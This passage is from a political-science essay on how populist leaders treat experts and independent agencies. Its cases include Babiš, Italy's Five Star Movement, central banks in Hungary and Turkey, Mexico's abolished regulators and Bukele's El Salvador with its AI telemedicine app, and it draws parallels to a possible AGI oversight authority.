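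Babiš recruited experts as an employer would. After ANO won the October 2017 election with 30 percent of the vote, he formed a minority government without coalition partners, which Buštíková and Guasti describe as a handpicked cabinet of ANO ministers and non-party experts. It lost its first confidence vote in January 2018, and he then had to share power with the Social Democrats and rely on Communist votes. Parliament still limited Babiš in a way that Ecuador's legislature no longer limited Correa.

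Babiš met little resistance inside ANO. The party had almost no members, depended on him for money, and owed him a large debt for past campaigns. In 2016 he told the Financial Times, "The party is me." His company Agrofert had bought the publisher MAFRA, which owned two of the main national newspapers, in 2013, and critics accused the papers of favouring him. Leaders normally face demands from party members and criticism from newspapers, but Babiš dominated his party and owned two of the papers.

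His business also created conflicts of interest. As finance minister from 2014 to 2017, and then as prime minister, he helped run a state that taxed, regulated and subsidised his own company. Parliament passed a law against such conflicts, and in 2017 he moved the company, Agrofert, into trust funds. Auditors for the European Commission later concluded that he still controlled it. This problem rarely arises in a private firm, where people accept that the owner profits from his own decisions.

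Buštíková and Guasti trace Babiš's appeal to the communist period, when the government claimed to rule scientifically and its propaganda called the dissidents of Charter 77, a human rights movement, a "self-proclaimed elite" out of touch with ordinary people. In the 1990s Václav Klaus, an economist who became prime minister, contrasted his own competence with the dissidents' moralising, and Babiš later mocked their motto of "truth and love". This history may explain why the message sounded familiar to Czechs, but it cannot fully explain Babiš's appeal, because Berlusconi and Trump succeeded with a similar message in countries that had never been communist.

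Guasti concludes in her article on the Czech case, part of the journal issue she edited with Buštíková, that courts, free media and civil society restrained Babiš most effectively. About 250,000 people demonstrated against him in Prague in June 2019. He narrowly lost the 2021 parliamentary election and lost the 2023 presidential election to Petr Pavel, a retired general.

He returned as prime minister in December 2025, after ANO won about 35 percent of the vote. Pavel had insisted that he first explain publicly how he would end his conflict of interest, and Babiš promised to give up Agrofert for good and place it in a trust with an independent administrator. This time he governed with two smaller parties, one from the far right and one that campaigned against European climate policy. His promise of businesslike government did not tie him to any particular programme, so he could keep it while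 changing allies.

### The Five Star Movement and its lawyer

The comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet consultant Gianroberto Casaleggio founded the Five Star Movement in 2009, and its rules stated that it was not a party. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Chris Bickerton Defines Technopopulism*, Bickerton explains that Casaleggio hoped to use the web to pool the everyday knowledge of nurses, engineers and teachers to solve problems as large as poverty and hunger. The members themselves were the experts. Bickerton thinks Grillo's distrust of official experts explains the movement's sympathy for opponents of vaccination. But Grillo did not reject facts as such, and had made his name by exposing scandals.

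From 2016, members of Italy's Five Star Movement used an online platform called Rousseau to comment on bills, select candidates and vote on major decisions. The leaders wrote the questions, and members usually voted the way the leaders wanted. In May 2018, 94 percent approved a programme for government with the Lega. Fewer than 45,000 people took part, about 0.4 percent of the nearly 11 million who had voted for the movement that March. Members occasionally rebelled, as in November 2019, when they voted to contest two regional elections that the leadership had wanted to skip.

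The movement had set out to do away with the intermediaries between citizens and power, but it came to depend on a private association that its voters could not remove. The association, headed by Casaleggio's son Davide, ran the platform, which the movement did not own, and each of the movement's members of parliament paid the association €300 a month. In 2019 Italy's data protection authority fined the association €50,000 after finding that the system could not rule out tampering by its operators. When Davide Casaleggio and the movement's leaders fell out in 2021, the association kept the membership list until the authority ordered it to hand the list over.

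In government, the movement turned to more conventional experts. In 2018 the movement and the Lega each refused to accept the other's leader as prime minister, so they chose Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who had never held elected office. He introduced himself as the defence lawyer of the Italian people. Giovanni Tria, an economics professor, became finance minister after the president rejected the coalition's first choice.

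Tria soon disagreed with the people who had appointed him. He wanted to keep the 2019 deficit to about 1.6 percent of national output, but the two parties' leaders insisted on 2.4. In a leaked recording from September 2018, Conte's spokesman threatened to purge finance ministry officials if they failed to find money for the movement's basic income scheme. In December the Five Star health minister, Giulia Grillo, who is not related to the comedian, dismissed the 30 appointed members of her ministry's main scientific council, saying she wanted to make room for others. Tria stayed in office. After Italy's borrowing costs rose and the European Commission rejected the budget, the government settled for a deficit of 2.04 percent.

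Italy only partly meets the test of technocratic populism, because no single leader controlled the experts. Conte answered to two rival party leaders and to a parliament that could remove him. When the Lega left the government in 2019, he formed another government with the centre-left. In 2021 Conte, who had entered government as an outside expert, became leader of the populist Five Star Movement.

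### Why some populists leave their economists alone

Tria's survival fits a pattern that Barrenechea and Dargent (2020), in *Populists and Technocrats in Latin America*, found among economic experts under nine South American presidents. In their account, a populist gives these experts real power, merely tolerates them, or replaces them with loyalists, depending on what voters elected him to do and whether money is short.

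Right-wing populists such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Álvaro Uribe in Colombia tended to cooperate with economists because they needed the support of business and foreign lenders. Left-wing populists had promised to spend, which put them at odds with their finance ministries. In hard times they kept the experts anyway and respected their budget limits, as Lucio Gutiérrez did in Ecuador. During a commodity boom they could get rid of the experts, as Hugo Chávez eventually did in Venezuela. Barrenechea and Dargent divide the nine presidencies into 11 cases, and 10 fit this pattern. The exception is Evo Morales in Bolivia. Their theory predicted that he would clash with his economists because he came to power in good times. They left out Correa because he was both the populist and the technocrat.

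In this account, experts keep their jobs when the leader needs other people to trust him. If he dismisses a respected finance minister, lenders react within hours and the government pays higher interest. Few other experts have such protection. If a president dismissed the head of an AI safety agency, investors might not react badly, and AI companies' share prices might even rise.

### What the pandemic showed

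Covid-19 made medical experts indispensable, even to leaders who had campaigned against the establishment. Guasti and Buštíková thought technocratic populists might gain from this at first, because they could decide on unpopular restrictions outside parliament and present them as the experts' decisions. In Guasti and Buštíková's journal issue, Buštíková and Pavol Baboš compare the Czech and Slovak governments during the first wave. Both governments bypassed the established crisis-management bodies, followed public opinion closely and politicised expertise.

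The Czech government closed its borders and required masks in March 2020, earlier than most of Europe, and by June the country had recorded only about 320 deaths. That summer Babiš boasted that the Czechs were "best in Covid". In August his health minister, Adam Vojtěch, announced that masks would again be compulsory in many public places from September. Regional and Senate elections were six weeks away, and within days, under pressure from Babiš among others, the ministry dropped most of the plan. Infections then rose steeply, and Babiš admitted in September that relaxing restrictions had been a mistake.

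Vojtěch resigned the same day. His successor, the epidemiologist Roman Prymula, lasted five weeks before a newspaper photographed him leaving a restaurant that should have been closed under his own rules. Jan Blatný, a haematologist, replaced him and refused to use a Russian vaccine that European regulators had not approved. President Miloš Zeman called for Blatný's removal, and Babiš dismissed him in April 2021. The fourth minister resigned in May over his financial declarations, and Babiš brought back Vojtěch. The retreat over masks and Blatný's dismissal both match the prediction that such leaders put popularity ahead of expert advice when the two conflict, though Prymula's departure had little to do with policy.

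Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, opposed the standard medical advice on COVID-19 from early on and called the disease a "little flu". His health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, a doctor, defended social distancing. In early April 2020 about three-quarters of Brazilians approved of the ministry's handling of the pandemic, more than twice the share who approved of Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro dismissed Mandetta two weeks later, although Guasti and Buštíková's account suggests that a populist would keep so popular an expert and share the credit. A popular expert is useful to a leader only while they agree, and becomes a rival if they disagree in public. The next minister, an oncologist, resigned within a month after disagreeing with Bolsonaro about the drug chloroquine, and an army general with no medical training took over.

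Conte, by contrast, set up a scientific committee in February 2020, broadly followed its advice and imposed the first national lockdown in Europe. He did much of this by prime ministerial decree, which left parliament with little to do. His popularity rose. Italy had still recorded more than 33,000 deaths by the start of June, largely because the virus had spread there before anyone noticed.

Death counts are a poor measure of populism's effects. By the end of March 2021, the Czech Republic had recorded more than 26,000 deaths, among the highest rates in the world. Belgium, with a slightly larger population and no populist party in government, had recorded about 23,000. The dismissals of Mandetta and Blatný are better evidence of how these leaders treated experts, since both men had defended positions that most of their profession shared.

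## What populist governments did to independent agencies before 2025

Babiš and Bolsonaro broke no rule when they dismissed health ministers, because leaders can dismiss ministers at will. The heads of independent agencies are supposed to be better protected from dismissal, but before 2025 populist governments replaced some of them, left other agencies short of money or members, and closed a few. Researchers have counted cases properly only for central banks.

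### Bauer and Becker's typology

Bauer and Becker (2020), in *Democratic backsliding, populism, and public administration*, sort populist governments by what they tried to do to the state bureaucracy as a whole. They name four strategies and say the choice among them depends on whether the populists want a strong state under their own command or a much smaller one, and on how robust the existing administrative order is when they take office.

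| | Fragile order | Robust order |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of the state | Capture (Orbán in Hungary) | Reform (Christoph Blocher in Switzerland) |
| Negative view of the state | Dismantling (Fujimori in Peru) | Sabotage (Trump's first term) |

Their German article of the same year, *Populistische Verwaltungspolitik*, describes the four cases. Orbán wanted a strong state, and he could take over the civil service because half-hearted reforms had left it weak. Fujimori blamed Peru's troubles on a self-serving establishment. He dismissed large numbers of officials, replaced regional governments with branches of the central one, and disabled the parts of the regulatory agencies that might delay privatisation. Blocher, one minister in a broad Swiss coalition, shrank his own justice and police department and conceded at the end of his term that he had achieved little more.

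Trump wanted to dismantle much of the federal bureaucracy in 2017, but Congress refused his deepest budget cuts and his plans to close several smaller agencies. He used appointments instead, giving some agencies to known critics and leaving others without a confirmed head. Scott Pruitt, his first choice to run the Environmental Protection Agency, had sued it more than a dozen times as attorney general of Oklahoma. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from Congress. Separate funding protects an agency only if its head wants to spend it, and in January 2018 the bureau's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money for the next quarter.

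Many ordinary governments also centralise power, move money between departments and appoint sympathetic officials. Under the test Bauer and Becker suggest, a new government acts normally when it replaces the top political officials, since the next government can replace them again. If it also tries to take that option away from its successors, it attacks the rules of competition that all parties are supposed to share.

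The typology is a good description but a weak forecasting tool. Bauer and Becker chose the four cases to illustrate the four types, and they call the scheme a first approximation. It is also hard to judge how robust an order is before somebody has tried to break it. Bauer and Becker acknowledge that much may depend on whether the populists hold enough seats to amend the constitution, and in Hungary this probably mattered more than the state of the civil service. Fujimori also did not treat all expert bodies alike. His government founded a competition and consumer agency, Indecopi, in 1992, and the constitution of 1993 barred the central bank from financing the treasury. By 2025 Bauer had presented a new set of four models in *Authoritarian drift, variegated paths*, with cases including Javier Milei of Argentina and Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico.

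### What happened to central banks

Four cases are too few to show how often populist governments interfere with independent agencies. Data on central banks give a partial answer, because nearly every country has a central bank, lawyers and economists have scored their legal independence for decades, and the press reports when a governor leaves.

Populist governments that want lower interest rates often attack the central bank in public, which alarms investors, even though they could threaten the governor in private, change the law or, in most countries, dismiss him. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) explains this with a model borrowed from the study of international crises, where a threat is more believable if making it harms whoever makes it. A government that accepts the damage from a public quarrel shows that it may go further, and the bank gives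 way before the government changes the law.

To test the model, they used machine learning to find mentions of political pressure on central banks in more than 9,000 country reports by analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit. Many kinds of governments pressured their central banks. Populists were much more likely to do it publicly, unless financial markets deterred them, and they were more likely to get what they wanted. Under the most populist governments, the interest-rate concession was about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points), according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*. Inflation also rose somewhat. Public pressure from other governments had no such effect.

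An average of 0.3 points is modest, and the method may exaggerate the contrast between populists and others, because analysts' reports will miss threats that a finance minister makes in private.

Gavin and Manger found that changes to central bank statutes were uncommon, but a later study found that central banks' legal independence tended to fall as populist rhetoric grew stronger. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, compared each of about 60 countries with itself over time from 1996 to 2018. The fall was about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another. Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove a governor before his term ended. Scheurer and her co-authors think that dismissal is too visible and damaging, and that pressure often makes it unnecessary.

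The two studies are compatible, since a few large changes in the law can lower an average while most statutes stay the same. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, because the second estimate is two and a half times the first even though both indexes are supposed to measure the same thing. The data also stop in 2018, a year before Erdoğan began dismissing governors.

Across all governments, though, legal reforms have mostly increased central bank independence. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count of reforms after 2016 in which 35 increased independence and 7 reduced it. They add that another scholar, using a different index, found many reforms over the past two decades that reduced it.

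Stronger laws protecting central bank independence may have made the appointment of governors more political. Lambert, Kokas and Michaelides (2024) gathered governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions, and found that political motives for choosing a governor became more common after the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to limit political interference. A government that can no longer give the bank orders has more reason to care who runs it. If the designers of an AGI authority make its head hard to dismiss, they should expect politicians to fight over the appointment instead.

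*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) uses news coverage to identify which of the 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024 had political motives. Most of the advanced economies had no political changes, but in four emerging economies at least three-quarters of the changes were political. Political replacements were thus concentrated in a few countries, and populists were not the only leaders who sought them. One of the paper's clearest examples is Argentina in 2015, where the incoming president, Mauricio Macri, a pro-business conservative, wanted the sitting governor out.

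After a government replaced a central bank governor for political reasons, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. If the new governor also held unorthodox views, forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by a percentage point more than in comparable countries. The early growth helps explain why governments were tempted, as does the prospect of cheap finance. *Fiscal Populism and Monetary Policy Rules* (Jácome, Magud and colleagues, 2026) finds that left-wing populist governments since 1960 have been associated with more central bank lending to the state. These benefits make a central bank worth capturing, and no populist government wanted to lose them by closing it. Milei promised to close Argentina's central bank but had not done so by the end of 2024.

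### Hungary: the same agencies with different people

Orbán's government kept most of Hungary's regulators and made some stronger. In 2010 it merged the telecommunications and broadcasting authorities into one body, and Orbán appointed Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, to a nine-year term as its head. Parliament then elected the other four members of its Media Council, all Fidesz nominees, also to nine-year terms.

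A long term, which normally protects a regulator's independence, here protected the governing party's choices from the next government. Bauer and Becker's test is meant to detect this. Szalai died in 2013, and her successor, Monika Karas, got a new nine-year term. Karas resigned in late 2021, some months early. The opposition had some hope of winning the election due the following April, and her departure let the existing government choose who would hold the post until 2030.

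The council's most useful power was over licences. In 2020 it refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station that often criticised the government, citing the station's two late reports on how much Hungarian music it played. Klubrádió went off the air in February 2021 and continued online. The decision was harder to attack than a ban would have been, because the council had used its ordinary legal powers and could point to a real breach of the rules.

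Orbán's government took longer to gain control of the central bank. Its governor, András Simor, had been appointed under a Socialist-led government and stayed until his term ended in March 2013, so data on early dismissals do not count him. But in 2010 parliament cut his pay by about three-quarters and took away his right to propose members of the rate-setting council. By August 2012 the four members chosen by the Fidesz majority could outvote Simor and his two deputies, and they began cutting rates against his wishes. When Simor's term ended, Orbán replaced him with György Matolcsy, the economy minister. The cuts lowered the rate from 7 percent to 0.9 percent by 2016. Inflation was close to zero, so they did little obvious harm at the time.

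However, an appointee with a long term may not stay loyal. In December 2022, with inflation above 20 percent, Matolcsy told a parliamentary committee that the government's price caps were making it worse. He was by then in his second six-year term, and the rules protected him from Orbán as well as from the opposition.

András Jóri, Hungary's data protection commissioner, was due to serve until 2014. At the end of 2011 parliament abolished his office and gave its work to a new authority with a different head. Because the work continued, abolishing the office mainly served to remove Jóri. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending his term early, but he did not get his job back.

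The government treated the civil service below these agencies similarly. In 2010, parliament passed a law that would have let ministries dismiss officials without giving a reason. When the Constitutional Court struck it down, the government made loyalty a formal part of staff appraisals, as Bauer and Becker describe. It also created a type of regulatory agency that could be set up by decree, without a vote in parliament.

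Such appointments can outlast the leader who made them. The Loop's *Populist governments as a threat from within the state* gives the example of Bolsonaro, who put hundreds of loyalists from the armed forces into senior posts in Brazil. Adam Glapiński, Poland's central bank governor and an old ally of the populist Law and Justice party, began a second six-year term in 2022 and stayed in office after the party lost power in 2023.

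### Turkey: one governor after another

In July 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, Erdoğan used a decree to give himself the power to appoint the central bank's governor and to shorten the governor's term. A year later he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had held interest rates at 24 percent to defend the currency. Erdoğan told members of his party that he had asked Çetinkaya to lower rates and Çetinkaya had not done so.

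The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates to 8.25 percent within a year. The lira fell to record lows, and Erdoğan dismissed him in November 2020. Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, then raised rates to 19 percent. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, the third such dismissal in 20 months. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticised high interest rates in a newspaper column. City AM's *Andrew Bailey* reports that Erdoğan ousted several governors for opposing lower rates, but he also dismissed Uysal, who had cut them.

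Turkey's official inflation rate passed 85 percent in October 2022. Turkey is an extreme case compared with the average concession that Gavin and Manger measured, and treating it as typical would lead readers to badly overestimate what populists usually do to central banks. It also suggests that the threat of market panic may do little to restrain a determined leader. The lira lost up to 15 percent when markets opened after Ağbal's dismissal, but Erdoğan did not reverse the dismissal.

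Defenders of political control can fairly point out that the norm of central bank independence Erdoğan defied is recent. GlobalCapital's *Autocrats are challenging central bank independence, perhaps rightly* notes that the Bank of France became independent only in 1993, and that the Bank of England began setting rates by itself only in 1997. Turkish voters knew who was responsible for the low rates, and they re-elected Erdoğan in May 2023. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argues in City AM's report that politicians who take over monetary policy tend to chase short-term gains and then lose control of the value of money. Turkey's inflation supports his economic argument, but it does not settle who should have the right to set interest rates.

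After the election Erdoğan changed course. He brought back a finance minister whom investors trusted and appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan, a former Wall Street banker, to run the central bank. The bank raised interest rates from 8.5 percent to 50 percent by March 2024, making the last increase under her successor, Fatih Karahan. It could tighten so quickly because it still had its powers and staff, though Erdoğan could change his mind again. A captured agency can recover in months if the ruler wants it to, which is much harder once the agency has been abolished.

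### Mexico: abolition by absorption

López Obrador, who became president in December 2018, complained that Mexico's autonomous agencies were expensive and served private interests. The constitution protected the independence of several of them, and at first he lacked the votes to change it, so he used his powers over appointments. In 2019 the Senate twice rejected his candidates for the energy regulator, the CRE, and he then appointed commissioners directly, as the law allowed after a second refusal. The transparency institute, INAI, needed five of its seven commissioners present to decide cases. In 2023 it was down to four, because he had vetoed two appointments and the Senate had made no others. It could not rule on any appeal for almost five months, until the Supreme Court allowed it to work with four.

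López Obrador had captured one agency and stalled another. In June 2024 his party, Morena, and its allies won enough seats, or nearly enough, to amend the constitution, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, took up his plan to abolish both agencies and five others. The Senate passed the plan by 86 votes to 42, according to Firstpost's *Mexico passes law to abolish regulatory bodies as Sheinbaum continues Obrador's reforms*. That was the minimum for a two-thirds majority of the 128 senators voting.

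The amendment took effect on December 21, 2024. The table follows the list in Milenio's *Declaran constitucional la desaparición de órganos autónomos en México* (2024) and the amendment itself, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación as *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024).

| Agency | Its work | Who received the work |
|---|---|---|
| INAI | Access to public information, personal data | Mainly the Anti-Corruption Ministry and internal control offices |
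| Cofece | Competition | A new competition authority |
| IFT | Telecommunications and broadcasting | The new competition authority, and the government for licences |
| CRE | Energy regulation | The Energy Ministry |
| CNH | Oil and gas | The Energy Ministry |
| Coneval | Measuring poverty, evaluating social policy | INEGI, the autonomous statistics office |
| Mejoredu | Evaluating education | The Education Ministry |

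The Mexican government abolished seven agencies but kept nearly all of their functions. The amendment ended the commissioners' terms, left the agencies' past decisions and contracts in force, and transferred their registers, platforms and computer systems to ministries or to INEGI. For the oil and gas commission, one sentence in a law published in March handled part of the transfer by requiring officials to read "Energy Ministry" wherever an information-sharing agreement mentions the commission (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025).

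A ruler can therefore take over an agency's powers by abolishing it, without having to appoint anybody to it or wait for a term to expire. This does not fit neatly into Bauer and Becker's scheme, in which leaders who believe in a strong state capture institutions and those who want less government dismantle them. López Obrador believed in a strong state, especially in energy, yet he and Sheinbaum dismantled agencies in order to strengthen ministries.

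The public's loss depended on which body took over each agency's work. INAI could order any federal body to release documents. Now someone refused by a ministry must generally appeal to another part of the same government, so the appeal no longer serves its main purpose, which was to have an outsider decide. Poverty measurement may suffer much less because it went to an autonomous office. The new competition authority falls in between. National Law Review's *Mexico Proposes Overhaul of Competition Authority in Constitutional Amendment* (2024) reports that it has its own assets and technical independence. Its president when it opened in October 2025 was Andrea Marván, who had headed Cofece. But the amendment lists competition among the duties of the federal executive. Companies can challenge the authority's decisions only through one kind of lawsuit, before elected specialist judges, and most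 decisions stay in force during the case.

The government argued that the change would simplify the bureaucracy and reduce costs and corruption, according to International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024). Critics answered that it weakened checks on the government and people's access to information. Mexico News Daily puts the expected saving at more than 4 billion pesos a year, or about $196 million. That is less than 0.05% of the federal budget, too little to explain a constitutional amendment. A better argument for the change is that elected ministers should answer for energy and telecommunications policy, as they do in many democracies. This argument is weaker for INAI, whose job was to check those ministers.

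A ministry could take over an AGI authority in the same way. It would get the authority's files, including its test results, and whatever access the authority had to companies' models. Only the officials who had the right to refuse a minister's request would not be transferred.

### From these cases to a base rate

Hungary, Turkey and Mexico are the well-known cases because so much happened there. *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration*, the main comparative volume, by Bauer, Peters and colleagues, has chapters on Trump, Mexico and Venezuela. As its title suggests, it mostly covers places where democracy was already in trouble, so a populist government that left its regulators alone would probably be left out. Barrenechea and Dargent's South American cases help correct for this selection, since several of those presidents kept their economists.

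The comparison also needs to include governments that are not populist. *COVID-19 kit distribution in six Latin American countries* covers medicines regulators during the pandemic, when several governments handed out packs of drugs for the disease. It reports that Mexico moved its regulator into the Health Ministry in 2020, and that the regulator then had no decisive role in approving the kits. But the regulators in Peru and Guatemala were also under their health ministries and lacked independence, and the study does not attribute this to populism. Some of the weakness that looks like the work of populists is ordinary in countries where governments have never let agencies become strong.

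The central bank studies support a rough ranking: public pressure is common, legal weakening is less common, and early dismissal is no more frequent than under other governments. Outright closure was rarer still among the agencies discussed here, and Mexico needed a constitutional majority to do it. This evidence is not enough to give an overall percentage for agencies under populists. The ranking may not hold for other agencies, because they lack the protection that lenders give a central bank. For example, no comparable group punished Mexico for closing INAI.

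If an AGI authority licensed AI developers, the closest precedents would be Hungary's Media Council and Mexico's IFT, which both decided who could use the airwaves. Orbán's party filled the Media Council with its own nominees, while Mexico's government closed the IFT and took over the licensing.

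## El Salvador under Nayib Bukele, 2019 to 2026

In 2025 Nayib Bukele's government founded a national agency for artificial intelligence in El Salvador. By then hardly any institution in the country could still refuse him, and he could have the agency designed as he liked. Orbán had filled an existing regulator with his own people, and Mexico's government had closed several, so founding an authority is a third option for populist leaders, alongside capturing or abolishing one.

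Bukele worked in advertising for his family's companies before he became mayor of a small town in 2012. In February 2019 he won the presidency with 53 percent of the vote, defeating the two parties that had governed since the civil war ended in 1992. He called their politicians "the same ones as always". He had left university without a degree and could not claim expertise as Correa did. Instead he asked voters to judge him by results, and he drew many of his advisers from the technology business. One of them, Brian Roemmele, began advising him in June 2024 on AI in education and business. The presidency's press office, quoted in La Prensa Gráfica's *Bukele nombró a experto en inteligencia artificial como uno de sus asesores* (2024), introduced Roemmele as an AI pioneer and an expert in "technology, music and payments".

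### Soldiers in the legislature, new judges in the courts

In February 2020 Bukele wanted the Legislative Assembly to approve a $109 million loan for the police and the army. His opponents controlled the Assembly and did not rush to approve it. On February 9 he walked into the chamber with armed soldiers and police, sat in the Assembly president's chair and prayed. Then he told the crowd outside that God had asked him to be patient, and gave the deputies another week. The next day the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ordered him to stop using the army in this way. A few weeks later, early in the pandemic, the same judges ruled that his government could not detain people for breaking quarantine without a law allowing it, and Bukele announced that he would not obey the ruling.

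In February 2021 Bukele's new party, Nuevas Ideas ("New Ideas"), won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly two-thirds. At its first session, on May 1, the new Assembly dismissed all five constitutional judges and the attorney general, Raúl Melara, whose office was investigating the government's pandemic purchases. Police escorted the replacement judges to the court that night.

Bukele's defenders can say that the deputies had just won a free election and that the constitution lets two-thirds of them remove these judges. But it also requires a specific cause already set out in law, and the deputies gave the judges no hearing.

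In August the Assembly voted to retire judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, about a third of the total. In September the new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although several articles of the constitution appeared to forbid it. El Faro, a Salvadoran investigative news outlet, spent five years collecting judges' testimony and official documents on what followed. In November 2026 it reported that Bukele controls the courts through transfers, dismissals and fear.

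### Bitcoin

Five weeks after the Assembly dismissed the judges, Bukele announced by video at a conference in Miami that El Salvador would make bitcoin legal tender. Within days the Assembly passed the law, which required businesses to accept bitcoin if they had the technology to do so. Most economists thought this unwise, and the World Bank declined to help, citing bitcoin's environmental impact and lack of transparency. The policy used new technology but was hardly technocratic, because Bukele had listened to bitcoin enthusiasts instead of the people who normally advise governments on monetary policy.

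Bukele argued that most Salvadorans had no bank account and that many lived on money from relatives abroad, which bitcoin could move cheaply. In September 2021 the government launched a phone wallet called Chivo, local slang for "cool", and gave every new user $30.

The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* the following February. Over 60 percent of the people who had downloaded Chivo had not used it again after spending the $30. Only about a fifth of businesses accepted bitcoin. The most active users were young, educated men who already had bank accounts, so the wallet largely failed to reach its intended users. Later polls by the Central American University in San Salvador found that about 12 percent of people used bitcoin at least once in 2023, and about 8 percent in 2024.

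Chivo also gave Salvadorans an early reason to worry about their data. According to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026), business people, journalists and human rights activists complained in 2021 that somebody had used their personal data in the wallet without permission.

No domestic institution could get the bitcoin law changed, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made changes a condition of a $1.4 billion loan. In January 2025 the Assembly made accepting bitcoin voluntary. This fits Barrenechea and Dargent's finding that populists restrain themselves when they need lenders.

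### The state of exception

Over the last weekend of March 2022, gangs killed 87 people. Bukele asked for emergency powers and the Assembly granted them within hours. Under the state of exception, police can arrest people without telling them why, hold them for 15 days instead of three before they see a judge, and listen to calls without a warrant. The constitution limits such a measure to 30 days at a time, but the Assembly has kept renewing it, and it was still in force in April 2026.

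The fall in the murder rate is the best argument for Bukele. The country recorded about 6,650 homicides in 2015, 1,147 in 2021 and 114 in 2024. The 2024 figure is fewer than two per 100,000 people, well below the rate in the United States. Gangs had extorted shops and bus companies and decided who could enter a neighbourhood. Poor people suffered most because they could not hire guards or move away. For many of them, the state of exception restored freedoms they had lost to the gangs long before Bukele took office.

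Bukele cannot take credit for the whole decline in homicides. They had halved by 2018, before he took office, and fell by another two-thirds before the state of exception began. El Faro reported in 2020 that his officials were negotiating with the gangs for fewer killings, and the US Treasury sanctioned two of those officials in 2021. The government denies making a deal. The homicide figures come from the government and leave out some deaths, including those of suspected gang members killed by the security forces. But these omissions are far too small to explain the 90 percent fall between 2021 and 2024, and many of Bukele's critics accept that the streets are much safer.

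Police and soldiers have detained more than 90,000 people, roughly one resident in 70. In November 2024, Bukele acknowledged that the authorities had released 8,000 innocent people. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody, and a 2023 law allows prosecutors to try hundreds of defendants together. Someone arrested by mistake would normally turn to a court, but by 2022 judges had good reason to fear for their jobs.

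Bukele overcame the legislature and the courts with an election victory, a two-thirds majority and the police. He did not need AI to do this, and most of his AI projects came later, when few people in El Salvador could still examine them on the public's behalf.

### Re-election without limit

In February 2024 Bukele won a second term with about 85 percent of the vote. Nuevas Ideas took 54 of the 60 seats in the Assembly, which had cut its size from 84 seats the year before. On election night he boasted that the voters had "pulverised" the opposition, and that El Salvador would be the first country with a single party in a full democracy. This was populist in Müller's terms, because Bukele treated the disappearance of rival parties as proof that the people were united. On July 31, 2025, the Assembly voted by 57 to 3 to let presidents run for re-election without limit and to lengthen their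 terms from five to six years.

The vote share is hard to dismiss, and most polls have put Bukele's approval above 80 percent. Publicity has helped him. la diaria's *El millonario aparato publicitario de Bukele financia campañas desinformantes* (2026), which presents an investigation by the fact-checking site Infodemia, describes how he has used his advertising experience, agencies and disinformation to promote his achievements. Fear may also inflate the polls. In a 2025 survey by the Central American University, nearly six in ten people thought that somebody who criticised the government could suffer for it. But publicity and fear probably account for only part of his support, since people could see that the gangs had gone.

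Associations outside the state have also become weaker. In May 2025 the Assembly passed a Foreign Agents Law with a 30 percent tax on the donations and transactions of non-governmental organisations. According to El Diario de Hoy's *Ley deja a discreción del gobierno a cuáles ONG aplicará impuesto* (2025), the government can decide which organisations have to pay. Two days before the vote, police arrested Ruth López, who investigated corruption for the human rights group Cristosal. She was still in prison in September 2026. In *If Trump told Bukele to release Ruth López from prison*, Gressier (2026) reports that her international lawyer, Jared Genser, was counting on allies in the US State Department and the White House. Gressier sees this reliance on US allies as a clear sign of Bukele's hold on the judiciary.

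López's kind of work would have been useful once the government began spending borrowed money on AI. *The new oligarchs of El Salvador* (Avelar, 2026) links the recent wealth of people close to Bukele to weak financial controls and suspect loans.

### An AI assistant in place of a clinic visit

In 2023 the government signed an agreement with Google to modernise public services, and Google opened an office in the country the next year. Diario La Página's *El Salvador y Google establecen acuerdo para continuar desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that Vice-President Félix Ulloa met the company's representatives in July 2026 to discuss further work on AI.

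The most ambitious result is DoctorSV, a telemedicine app that the government launched in 2025 with support from Google and CAF, a Latin American development bank. Patients talk to a doctor by video. In April 2026, Bukele presented a second phase on television, in which an AI assistant checks a patient's records and questionnaire answers for signs of chronic disease. It orders laboratory tests without an appointment and suggests a classification to the doctor when the results come back. It then sends messages and schedules calls to help the patient keep up the treatment. Bukele compared the assistant to a person dedicated to each Salvadoran, which he said even private medicine could not offer.

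For somebody who lives hours from a hospital, a video consultation can save a day's wages. Iván Solano, who heads the country's Medical College, accepts that the app may be an immediate solution for some people, but objects that it gets preferential funding and supplies and that the government pays for it with a loan. Rafael Aguirre of the social security doctors' union says that a doctor who cannot physically examine a patient may miss complications or notice them late, and that chronic illness needs regular monitoring in person.

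Whether DoctorSV helps the poor depends on whether it adds to existing clinics or replaces them. Global Voices reports that the government dismissed more than 7,700 public health workers in 2025. *Bukele's Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment* (Alvarado and Reyes, 2026) describes the app as one of the administration's main ways of replacing thousands of primary-care staff dismissed under cuts prescribed by the IMF. Some patients may therefore be using the app because their village no longer has a doctor.

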